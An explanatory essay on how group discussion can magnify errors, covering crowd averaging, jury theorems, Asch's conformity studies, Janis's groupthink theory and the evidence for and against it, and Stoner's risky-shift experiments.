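# Groupthink and group polarisation: how discussion can magnify initial errors

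## What does it mean for discussion to magnify an error?

Groupthink and group polarisation are ideas from social psychology about how discussion can lead a group to a poor answer. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decision-making in which the wish for unanimity overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Group polarisation occurs when, after discussion, a group moves further in the direction its members already leaned on average. Juries, cabinets and company boards talk before they decide, mostly because people expect discussion to expose mistakes. It often does, but it can also leave a group further from the truth than the average of its members' initial opinions.

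*Group Judgments*, a 2005 law review article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distinguishes statistical groups from deliberating groups. A statistical group's members give separate judgements, which are combined by averaging or voting without discussion, while a deliberating group's members talk before they reach a judgement. Comparing the members' combined opinions from before a discussion with the group's final answer shows whether the discussion moved the group closer to the truth or further from it.

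Statistical groups can be hard to beat. At an English fair, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. When 56 students guessed the number of beans in a jar that held 850, their average of 871 was closer than all but one of their individual guesses. These are showcase examples, and Sunstein also describes a failure. Law professors at the University of Chicago guessed the weight of the fuel that powers space shuttles, which is four million pounds. Their median guess was 200,000 pounds, and one enormous guess raised the mean to almost 56 million.

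### Three guesses

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. Their mean is 90, so their combined judgement is off by 10. Then they talk and settle on one number. If they settle on 98, discussion has corrected most of the error. If they settle on 90, discussion has propagated the error, carrying it into the final answer unchanged. If they settle on 80, discussion has doubled the error. This is an example of error amplification, in which the group's judgement after discussion is further from the truth than the members' combined judgement was before it.

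This can happen without anyone making an extreme guess. The answer 80 lies well inside the range of the original guesses, and the group reaches it if the person who said 70 happens to be persuasive. Once all three people agree on 80, an outsider can no longer see that their original guesses were spread over 40 units, which would have been a reason to be careful.

The squared error of the mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. The guesses miss by 30, 10 and 10, so their squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The variance is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or 266.7. The mean misses by 10, so its squared error is 100, which equals 366.7 − 266.7.

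This holds for any set of numerical guesses. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem and writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". The proof splits each person's error into two parts, the guess minus the group's mean and the mean minus the truth (−20 and −10 for the guess of 70). When the sum of these parts is squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the mean.

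Once everyone agrees, the variance is zero and the group is exactly as wrong as its members:

| | Group's squared error | Members' average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion (mean 90) | 100 | 366.7 | 266.7 |
| All agree on 98 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All agree on 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All agree on 85 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| All agree on 80 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

When the members agree on 85, they become more accurate on average, with their mean squared error falling from 366.7 to 225, but the group's answer gets worse. A researcher who tracked only the members' own accuracy would count the discussion as a success.

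Disagreement is not good in itself. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) cautions that a more varied set of guesses has the better mean only when the average individual error is the same in both sets. Replacing the guess of 70 with 40 raises the variance from 266.7 to 866.7, but it lowers the mean to 80 and quadruples its squared error. Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Sunstein expects guesses to be too low if an experimenter holding a jar of 800 beans remarks that many such jars contain 500, and their mean would then be too low as well.

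### Majority votes

The classic result for questions with only two possible answers is the 1785 jury theorem of the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form, which assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right (competence), and that whether one voter is right is statistically unrelated to whether another is (independence). Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority is right rises with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties, and approaches certainty.

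If three voters are each right with probability 0.67, all three are right with probability 0.67³, or 0.301. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.67² × 0.33, or 0.444. So the majority is right 74.5% of the time, compared with 67% for one person alone. With eleven such voters, the majority is right 88% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority vote among three people is right only 35% of the time, and among eleven only 25%. Voting can therefore magnify error without any discussion, so a bad verdict from a deliberating group is not by itself evidence that deliberation caused the error.

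Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it doesn't make their votes statistically independent, because the voters have usually seen the same evidence. Suppose all the jurors rely on one witness, who is honest in 80% of trials and lies convincingly in the other 20%. Each juror is right with probability 0.8 when the witness is honest and 0.3 when the witness lies, which makes a single juror right 70% of the time overall. A huge jury is right in nearly all the honest cases and wrong in nearly all the others, so it is right in about 80% of trials, and adding more jurors doesn't improve that. When the witness lies, adding jurors reduces the chance of a correct verdict from 30% to almost zero.

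Sunstein is less concerned about this and writes that the theorem is robust to violations of independence. That seems fair for mild correlations, but it can't be right when everybody has heard the same misleading witness.

### Why people follow one another

In a discussion, unlike in averaging or secret voting, people hear one another's views before they settle their own. They may then change their answers for two different reasons. Informational influence is changing one's view because one takes others' views or arguments as evidence. Reputational pressure is changing or hiding one's view to avoid disapproval. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, whose 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* used "normative" influence to mean the pull of other people's expectations. This is a little wider than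 fear of disapproval because it includes a sense of obligation.

*Opinions and Social Pressure*, by the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), describes the best-known illustration. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and called out, one after another, which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds these students gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student sat near the end and answered after hearing nearly all of them. People who judge these lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students Asch tested this way erred in 36.8% of their answers.

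Both kinds of influence appeared in the interviews that followed. Some students had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. To test how much speaking in public mattered, Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, had 14 students write their answers down while the majority still called theirs out. The error rate fell to 12.5%. Reputational pressure therefore seems to account for a good part of the original effect, though the sample was small. The remaining errors did not come purely from informational influence, since 13 of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

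Deutsch and Gerard put each student behind a partition, with buttons to press and lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Students made an average of 5.92 errors in this anonymous setting and 7.08 face to face, out of 24 rounds with a false majority. When the five groups with the fewest errors were promised theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47, even though choices were still anonymous. Students apparently made more errors because they now felt they owed something to their group. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned such an obligation unprompted, and none did in the version without a prize. But the prize may also have persuaded students that the others were trying hard, which would have made the others' answers look like better evidence.

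The effect has lasted. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the line task in Switzerland with 210 participants and reported an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. When they used political statements instead of lines, 38% of responses conformed.

Still, Asch's results are easy to overstate. Nearly two thirds of his students' answers under pressure were correct, and about a quarter of the students never gave in. A single partner who told the truth cut errors to a quarter of their previous level. The experiments also involved no discussion in the ordinary sense, because nobody gave reasons for their answers. They show that hearing other people's answers can be enough to spoil a judgement that almost everyone gets right alone.

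### Group polarisation and division in society

Group polarisation is a shift in the average opinion of one group. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, describes it as members of a deliberating group ending up at a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. The term causes confusion because "polarisation" ordinarily means that a society is splitting into camps. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) separates nine meanings of the word in the research literature, including spread (the distance between the two most extreme opinions) and dispersion (how widely opinions scatter overall).

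Three people rate a proposal on a scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for), with 0 as the neutral point. Their ratings are 0, +1 and +2, which average +1. A group's initial leaning is the side of the neutral point on which its average lies before discussion, so this group's is "for". After talking, all three choose +2. The group has polarised, since its average moved from +1 to +2, while the spread of opinion inside it fell from 2 to 0. If a second group leans the other way and moves from an average of −1 to −2, the gap between the two groups doubles from 2 to 4. Group polarisation can increase division between groups in this way, but a society can also divide for reasons unrelated to discussion, and a single group can polarise without an opposing group.

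Group polarisation also differs from error amplification, because the neutral point need not be the right answer. In the example, the move from +1 to +2 was an improvement if the right answer is +3, but it doubled the group's error if the right answer is 0. Many questions that groups discuss, such as how much risk is worth taking, may have no agreed right answer to measure error against.

*Four Failures of Deliberating Groups* (Sunstein and Hastie, 2008) covers these problems in one classification. Deliberating groups may amplify their members' errors, polarise, or fall into cascades, in which people follow the earliest speakers and withhold what they themselves know. They may also focus on facts that everyone already has and neglect facts that only one member holds. Sunstein and Hastie trace all four failures to informational signals, reputational pressure or both. They add that many groups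 do no better than their average or median member did before the discussion, and sometimes do worse. The list is useful, but it mixes results with causes. Amplified error is a result, cascades and the neglect of unshared facts are ways of producing it, and polarisation may or may not produce it. Sunstein and Hastie also weakened their claims in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2015), where they wrote that groups "sometimes", rather than "often", end up more extreme, and that the two influences help to explain the four failures, rather than that they explain them.

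## What is groupthink, and has Janis's theory held up?

Janis made the word "groupthink" famous, but Whyte (1952) had already used it in *Groupthink*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*. Whyte used it for a "rationalized conformity" that he saw spreading through American companies and schools, by which he meant the belief that a group's values are right and good as well as convenient. He was attacking a social philosophy and said little about how committees reach bad decisions.

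The term's present meaning dates from the early 1970s. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, Janis had read about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and wondered how President John F. Kennedy and his advisers could have accepted "such a stupid, patchwork plan". While teaching a seminar at Yale, he suggested that the White House had behaved like the ordinary small groups he studied, whose members sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity. In *Groupthink*, an essay from this period, Janis called this tendency concurrence-seeking and argued that groupthink sets in when it comes to dominate a cohesive group. He took the form of the word from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and wanted it to sound unpleasant.

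Janis thought groupthink came mainly from an inner reluctance to create disunity, which inclines each member to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. He argued that this reluctance grows as a group becomes more cohesive, while fear of punishment for speaking out declines because members feel accepted. Psychologists call private acceptance of the group's view internalisation, and they call public agreement without private agreement compliance. Most of the errors in Asch's line experiment look like compliance, since they disappeared when students answered in writing, but a secret ballot would not prevent the internalisation Janis described.

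Janis also limited his claim. He wrote that all close groups may have a mild tendency towards groupthink without harm to their decisions, and that a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry probably makes better decisions than any of its members would alone.

### The causal chain

Janis developed the theory in books of 1972 and 1982. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review, set out the mature version as a causal sequence:

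1. **Antecedents.** Cohesiveness must be at least moderate. It is necessary but not sufficient, and groupthink becomes likely when other conditions join it. Some are structural faults: insulation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, and members with similar backgrounds and ideology. Others belong to a stressful situation, such as an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or low self-esteem after recent failures.
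2. **Concurrence-seeking.** Members strive for agreement.
3. **Eight symptoms.** These are an illusion of invulnerability, collective rationalisation, belief in the group's own morality, stereotypes of outsiders, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information.
4. **Seven defects of decision-making.** The group surveys too few alternatives and too few objectives, fails to re-examine its preferred choice or the options it rejected, searches poorly for information, processes it selectively, and makes no contingency plans.
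5. **A lower probability of success.**

The last step is only probable. A group can go through all the earlier steps and still succeed by luck, and a careful group can fail, so a bad outcome does not show that groupthink occurred.

### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had inherited the plan from the previous administration and approved it after a series of meetings with some of the most admired people in American government.

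The antecedents are fairly easy to find. Kennedy's advisers were a close and confident circle, and secrecy kept most outsiders away from the plan. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but Janis faulted him for letting CIA representatives dominate every meeting and rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it. Procedures were also loose. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* blames the fiasco on Kennedy's decision to dismantle his predecessor's formal staff system, an explanation that requires only one of the structural faults and no cohesiveness.

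Janis tied most of the symptoms to specific incidents. The advisers assumed they could keep America's role secret, even after news of the plan began to leak (invulnerability). They wrongly believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade, and that he could not put down uprisings in support of the exiles (stereotypes). When Senator William Fulbright set out his misgivings at a meeting, Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Janis took this as a sign that the group assumed its own morality.

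The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, objected strongly in a memorandum but said little at the meetings, and later reproached himself for it (self-censorship). At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked each member for a vote but did not call on Schlesinger (pressure). Schlesinger later described a "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", although Kennedy, his secretary of state Dean Rusk and his defence secretary Robert McNamara held quite different assumptions about the plan (the illusion of unanimity). Janis called Rusk and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, mindguards. Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger at a birthday party to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind, and Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

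The essay's clearest example of rationalisation comes from the Vietnam War. In 1964 some policymakers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if that failed, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough.

As a result, none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's planners about the three beliefs concerning Castro's forces, although the invasion depended on them. Discussion also failed to bring out existing doubts, so the group's position may well have been worse than some members' private opinions. Error amplification would require it to be worse than their average opinion, but nobody can tell whether it was, because nobody recorded those opinions beforehand.

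Eighteen months later, American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nearly the same people met and chose a naval blockade, after which the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis credited the outcome to changes in procedure. Kennedy brought in outside experts, divided the group into subgroups, and stayed away from some meetings. Janis later recommended such practices as precautions. The comparison is appealing because the group's membership barely changed, so stupidity is a poor explanation of the first failure.

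The Cuban missile crisis is a less clear case than it looks, though. The psychologist Clark McCauley pointed out in 1989 that the group made two decisions. It quickly agreed that a tough military response was necessary, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and only then deliberated carefully about what form it should take. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Qureshi, 2026) goes further and argues that faulty premises guided the group throughout. Its members thought the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, when in Qureshi's view the Soviets were responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. The White House also smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser because he favoured a peaceful solution. If the crisis had ended in war, people could easily have presented these facts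 as symptoms of groupthink.

### Tests on historical cases

Janis based the theory on a handful of decisions. Besides the Bay of Pigs, his examples of groupthink were the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Truman's decision to send troops into North Korea, the escalation in Vietnam and the Watergate cover-up, which he added in 1982. His examples of good decision-making were the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over those 25 years, and many of them re-examined the same cases.

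McCauley looked for eight possible antecedents of groupthink in eight decisions, six of which he classed as groupthink. Cohesiveness and external threat were present in all eight decisions, so neither could explain why some groups did well and others badly. Aldag and Fuller counted how often the other six antecedents appeared. They were present in 21 out of 36 cases (58%) in the groupthink decisions and 5 out of 12 (42%) in the two good decisions. Watergate had all six, and without it the groupthink figure falls to 15 out of 30 (50%).

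The pattern is even weaker case by case. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) includes a table of McCauley's results, in which the Bay of Pigs and the careful part of the missile crisis each have five of the eight antecedents. Pearl Harbor has three, fewer than the Marshall Plan's four. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a simple count of antecedents. McCauley concluded that particular ones mattered, namely insulation, homogeneity and a leader who promotes a favoured solution.

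He also asked whether members had really been persuaded. In four of the six groupthink decisions he saw internalisation, meaning that members came to believe in the decision, as Janis would expect. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions he saw compliance, meaning that members went along without being persuaded. This is a problem for the theory because the Bay of Pigs is its founding case, and Schlesinger's silence there looks much more like a response to reputational pressure than a loss of critical thought.

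The most ambitious historical test came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They took Janis's seven cases and three others that he had suggested might be groupthink, and described each with a Q-sort, in which a coder sorts a fixed set of statements by how well they fit. The coders sorted the statements according to the views expressed in books and articles about each case. Tetlock and colleagues then compared these descriptions with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results agreed with all seven of Janis's classifications. Of the three other cases, Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted groupthink, but the American missions to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran did not.

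They also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to symptoms, and symptoms to defects. The links from cohesiveness and from a stressful situation were weak. This is the best evidence for the middle of the chain, but it counts against cohesiveness, the part Janis considered most important. However, ten cases are very few for a model with this many parts, and the historians whose accounts the coders used already knew how each decision had turned out.

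Part of the problem with cohesiveness is how to define it. Bertram Raven, analysing Watergate in 1974, found that President Nixon's men often disliked one another. Loyalty to Nixon and a strong desire to belong to the inner circle held them together. As Esser recounts, Janis replied that the real decision-making group had five members, not the twelve Raven had considered, and that those five did get on. Paul 't Hart later found the same loyalty to a leader without warmth among members in the Iran–Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms deals. Cohesiveness is a loosely defined cause if its presence depends on which people one counts as the group.

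Evidence for the symptoms is more mixed. In 1979 Tetlock compared public statements by leaders in three of Janis's groupthink cases with statements by leaders in the two decisions he considered successes. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and made more positive references to the United States and its allies, as Janis would predict. Contrary to his theory, however, they were not more negative about their opponents. Public statements are also limited evidence of groupthink, because leaders write them to persuade, and a leader who understood an issue well might still describe it simply.

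### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching, but the company's managers overruled them.

Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the presidential commission's report on the accident as evidence for or against some element of groupthink. Supporting statements outnumbered opposing ones by two to one, or about 59 to 29. The ratio rose during the 24 hours before launch and then stayed high.

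A ratio like this is hard to interpret without another to compare it with. Investigators write accident reports to explain what went wrong, so these reports should contain more evidence of bad decision-making than of good. Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that they had no comparison group and that the defects they found might fit any theory of poor decisions. Aldag and Fuller add that the commission's report contained no statements about cohesiveness, and that the rising ratio might show only that people were converging on a decision, as any group does when a deadline approaches.

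Other researchers found different symptoms using the same report. Gregory Moorhead and colleagues found all eight in a 1991 analysis, while Esser found five in a 1995 case study, leaving out invulnerability, morality and stereotyping. Researchers disagreed more about the failed Iranian hostage rescue. One author found all eight symptoms in it, while Tetlock and colleagues concluded that it was not groupthink at all. The symptoms seem to be loose enough that careful readers can disagree about whether they are present.

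*Challenger* also doesn't fit easily with an illusion of unanimity, because the engineers objected openly. The failure was in the response to their dissent, which authority and schedule pressure may explain just as well as groupthink does.

### Do defective procedures lead to worse outcomes?

The final link has held up better. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War for the seven defects. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that new evidence showed their sources on the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, to be incomplete. This objection is serious because if the best-documented case needs rescoring, others may too.

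In a later study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) analysed 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the decision process from case studies and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and the quality of its information processing were both related to outcomes, while features of the situation were barely related to them. This agrees with what Tetlock and colleagues found about structural faults and stress. It supports the useful but modest claim that well-organised groups tend to do better, which could be true even if Janis's theory of groupthink is wrong.

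### Laboratory tests

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, since the researcher creates the conditions before anyone knows the result. They have mostly gone badly for cohesiveness.

Matie Flowers ran the first laboratory test of Janis's theory in 1977. She put students into four-person groups of either friends or strangers and gave them a crisis at a school to resolve. She had trained the leaders either to press for their own solution or to encourage discussion. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. It made no difference whether the members were friends.

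Carrie Leana (1985) asked groups to decide which employees a business should lay off. Her cohesive groups had worked together in class for 15 weeks, and the others were strangers. Directive leaders again reduced the number of solutions that groups proposed and discussed. But the strangers held back more information than the cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Groups with directive leaders also tended to accept the leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less, which again looks like compliance.

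Michael Callaway and Esser (1984) varied cohesiveness by telling members that they were, or were not, likely to be compatible. In one task, groups ranked items by their value for surviving at sea, which researchers can score against an expert ranking. Neither cohesiveness nor instructions to consider alternatives fully affected the quality of decisions. The results were closer to Janis's theory when the researchers re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they felt. Highly cohesive groups without good procedures disagreed least and made the worst decisions. This is suggestive, but sorting groups after the fact is a weak test, because how smoothly the discussion went may have affected how close members felt.

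Their other task, a puzzle about buying and selling a horse, showed no effect even after the new sorting. Callaway and Esser thought it unsuitable because its single correct answer quickly becomes obvious. The puzzle has high demonstrability, meaning that anyone who proposes the correct answer can prove it to the others, so a wish for harmony can do little damage.

*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, reports the experiment most favourable to Janis's theory. The researchers assigned 180 students to 60 groups of three and asked them how to raise the output of an assembly line held up by an ageing worker. In the high-cohesiveness condition, members wore badges with a group name and spent five minutes listing what they had in common, while other groups listed their differences. In the high-threat condition, a video camera appeared to be recording,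 and the experimenter said that tapes of poorly functioning groups would be used in training classes. Two coders then rated the solutions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average quality of solution | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesiveness | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesiveness | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat raised the quality of decisions by 1.55 points in the groups without badges and lowered it by 1.01 in the groups with them. So groups with both cohesiveness and threat made worse decisions than groups with only one, which is close to what Janis had in mind. But his theory does not explain why the groups with neither did just as badly as those with both.

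The symptoms did not fully match Janis's theory, either. As it predicts, members of cohesive groups were more confident and thought their solutions less risky. But they also felt more comfortable raising points that others might dislike, and threatened groups reported slightly less annoyance with dissenters. Neither cohesion nor threat changed how many alternatives members listed or how many facts they remembered. Turner and colleagues suggest that people affected by groupthink may not notice their own faulty reasoning, so questionnaires would miss it. This may be true, but it makes the symptoms very hard to test.

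In a further experiment, Turner and colleagues gave some of the threatened, cohesive groups a distraction they could use as an excuse for doing poorly. These groups made better decisions than those without an excuse. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a collective effort to protect the group's image of itself. This mechanism is plausible, but it changes Janis's theory quite a lot, because the danger now comes from a threat to a shared identity rather than from friendliness.

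In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues reviewed nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesiveness and decision quality. Cohesiveness showed signs of harming decisions when it rested on members liking one another, rather than on commitment to the task or pride in the group, and when groups were large. This finding is narrower than Janis's claim and came from dividing up a small set of studies.

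Leadership is the only antecedent with consistent support. *Testing the groupthink model*, a laboratory study, found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster than other groups. Turner and Pratkanis note, however, that the leadership experiments showed only that discussions got narrower, not that decisions got worse. Aldag and Fuller observe that a group whose leader discourages alternatives will almost by definition survey them incompletely, so part of the result follows from the experimental instructions.

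Won-Woo Park's 2000 study is the broadest experimental test of Janis's predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that two of the 23 predictions Park tested received significant support, seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction, and the other 14 showed nothing clear. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 23 tests would be significant by chance even if no relationships existed, so two successes are hardly better than luck. Seven reversals are much harder to explain by chance. Park nevertheless described the theory as partially correct.

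### Objections to the theory

Critics have attacked how Janis built the theory as well as its predictions. The main complaint in Aldag and Fuller is that he and his followers mostly studied decisions they already knew to be disasters. Suppose that eight in ten policy groups contain someone who keeps quiet about a doubt, whether or not the decision turns out well. A researcher who studies five fiascos can expect to find self-censorship in four of them, and may wrongly conclude that it causes fiascos. Researchers can avoid this mistake only by studying successes just as closely. Janis did include two, but that is too few to establish how common the symptoms are in groups that decide well.

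Hindsight makes this problem worse. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that when people learn a group performed badly, they infer that its process was bad. Kennedy's confidence that his role would stay secret looks like an illusion of invulnerability because the secret came out. If the invasion had succeeded, historians might have called the same confidence good judgement.

Critics also doubt that the symptoms belong together. If groupthink is a single syndrome, a group with one symptom should tend to have the others. Moorhead and John Montanari gave 197 people a questionnaire on the eight symptoms and used factor analysis to see which answers rose and fall together. They found four clusters instead of eight distinct symptoms, and one cluster combined morality, unanimity and rationalisation. In the first experiment by Turner and colleagues, groups that reported more agreement reported less annoyance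 with dissenters (a correlation of −0.51), whereas Janis would expect pressure and apparent unanimity to go together. Poor measurement may be partly to blame. On one commercial questionnaire, answers to the five questions for each symptom were so inconsistent that their reliability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

This matters because defenders often count a few symptoms as a case of groupthink. Esser favours treating groupthink as a syndrome that is easier to identify the more elements are present, which seems reasonable for a complicated phenomenon. Janis was stricter, writing in 1989 that practically all the symptoms should be present, along with the antecedents and the defects. Very few of the events that people call groupthink would meet his standard, though a looser one would include almost any committee.

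New documents have also weakened Janis's original cases. In 1998 Roderick Kramer of Stanford re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs that Janis could not have used. He concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences and tried to avoid losses and damage to their reputations. They also took more advice from outside their inner circles than Janis had thought. If Kramer is right, the decisions may have been just as flawed, but the advisers' wish for harmony was not the main reason.

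In 2005, another psychologist, Robert Baron, argued that the symptoms of groupthink are real but occur in all kinds of groups. He argued that Janis's antecedents are not necessary to produce the symptoms and often do not even strengthen them. He proposed that identification with a group, clear group norms and low confidence in one's own ability are enough. Asch's results fit this well, since many of his students went along with the others even though they faced no crisis and had no leader to please. Baron's version explains why experimenters keep finding conformity without finding that cohesiveness matters. But if groupthink is not specific to elite groups under stress, it can no longer explain why those groups in particular have fiascos.

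### Was cohesiveness ever properly tested?

Defenders of the theory can fairly object that some laboratory experiments did not recreate the kind of group Janis described. Telling three strangers that their personalities match does not make them comparable to Kennedy's cabinet. Turner and colleagues argue that Janis meant people who see themselves as a group and value their membership because the group is pleasant or prestigious. Most experimenters created neither condition. They also used crises that threatened nobody in the room, and tasks on which a group was unlikely to do very badly. Aldag and Fuller, though hostile to the theory, agree that studying undergraduates working on invented problems is a poor way to test it.

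The reply does not rescue the theory. Leana's students had worked together for 15 weeks, and they shared more information than strangers did. Turner and colleagues designed their experiment to make groupthink as likely as possible, and their groups made poor decisions without most of the symptoms that the theory says lead to them. Historical cases avoid the problem of artificiality, since the groups were real, powerful and often close, but cohesiveness still did not distinguish the bad decisions from the good. McCauley found that all eight of Janis's groups were cohesive, so they may have been too cohesive for differences between them to show. In that case, they can't be evidence that cohesiveness is dangerous either.

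Evidence from working organisations has given Janis's theory little support. In a 1999 study of teams, Choi and Kim found that traits such as belief in the group's moral superiority, which Janis considered a symptom of groupthink, were associated with less concurrence-seeking and better performance.

### Which links hold?

| Link in Janis's chain | Historical cases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesiveness leads to concurrence-seeking | Weak, since good and bad decisions both came from cohesive groups | Little support, with several results in the opposite direction |
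| Structural faults lead to concurrence-seeking | Fairly strong, especially for insulation and promotional leadership | Directive leaders narrow discussion, and poor procedures sometimes do |
| A stressful situation leads to concurrence-seeking | Weak | Mixed: threat harmed cohesive groups and helped others in the study by Turner and colleagues |
| Concurrence-seeking leads to the symptoms, and these to the defects | Strong in ten cases, but from accounts by people who knew the outcome | Poor, since the symptoms do not appear together as predicted |
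| Defects make success less likely | Supported in sets of 19 and 31 decisions | Little direct evidence |

Janis's causal chain as a whole has never passed a test. What survives is mostly advice that does not depend on it. A leader who announces a preference early will hear fewer alternatives, and a group that does not examine its options will tend to choose worse. Cohesiveness, which Janis considered central, has the weakest support, so there is little evidence for breaking up a friendly team to prevent groupthink.

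None of this has made the word less popular. Aldag counts 15 uses of it by Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, in evidence to Parliament about the Covid-19 pandemic. Aldag doesn't object to using "groupthink" to mean too much striving for agreement, as long as evidence of such striving isn't taken as proof of Janis's model. He objects to the circular use, in which groupthink means whatever went wrong in a group before a bad decision, so every bad decision counts as proof of it.

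Nearly all of this research compares one group with another, or a good decision with a bad one. Very little of it compares a group's judgement with its members' opinions before they talked, and better tests of the chain would not fill that gap.

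## What did Stoner and Moscovici find?

James Stoner, a master's student in industrial management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether groups take more or less risk than individuals. In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), he compared groups' decisions with what their members had thought beforehand.

Stoner's groups took more risk than their members had on average, whereas people had usually expected groups to be timid or at best average. St. Jean (1970) reviews this early work in *Information and Interaction in Group Risk Taking* and cites Whyte, who used the word "groupthink" before Janis did, as arguing in 1956 that committees suppress boldness. In 1960 the psychologists Cartwright and Zander concluded from several studies that a group's decision probably lands near the average of its members' own decisions.

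### Advice for a chess player

Stoner used a questionnaire that the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had devised in 1959 to measure how much risk individuals will accept. It describes 12 people who must each choose between a safe course and a more attractive one that may fail. In one item a low-ranked chess player, Mr G, meets the tournament favourite in an early match. Mr G notices a deceptive manoeuvre that would bring a quick win if it worked and almost certain defeat if it didn't. The respondent advises Mr G by ticking the lowest chance of success at which he should try it. The options are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 in 10.

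A lower answer is therefore riskier. Someone who ticks 1 in 10 would have Mr G gamble on a 1 in 10 chance of success, while someone who ticks 10 in 10 would have him go ahead only if success were certain. A person's risk score is the sum of their 12 answers.

Stoner's participants first answered alone, then met in groups and discussed each problem until they agreed on an answer. Suppose five people privately tick 3, 3, 5, 5 and 7, which average 4.6. If they then agree on 5, the group has roughly averaged its members' views, but if they agree on 3, it has moved 1.6 points towards risk. Stoner found a significant movement towards risk over the questionnaire as a whole, which psychologists came to call the risky shift.

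Stoner's participants were all male graduate students of industrial management. They may have shifted towards risk because they believed that future managers should be bold, and the group reminded them of it. Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, therefore repeated the experiment with liberal arts undergraduates, in all-male and all-female groups of strangers, and found that both sexes shifted towards risk.

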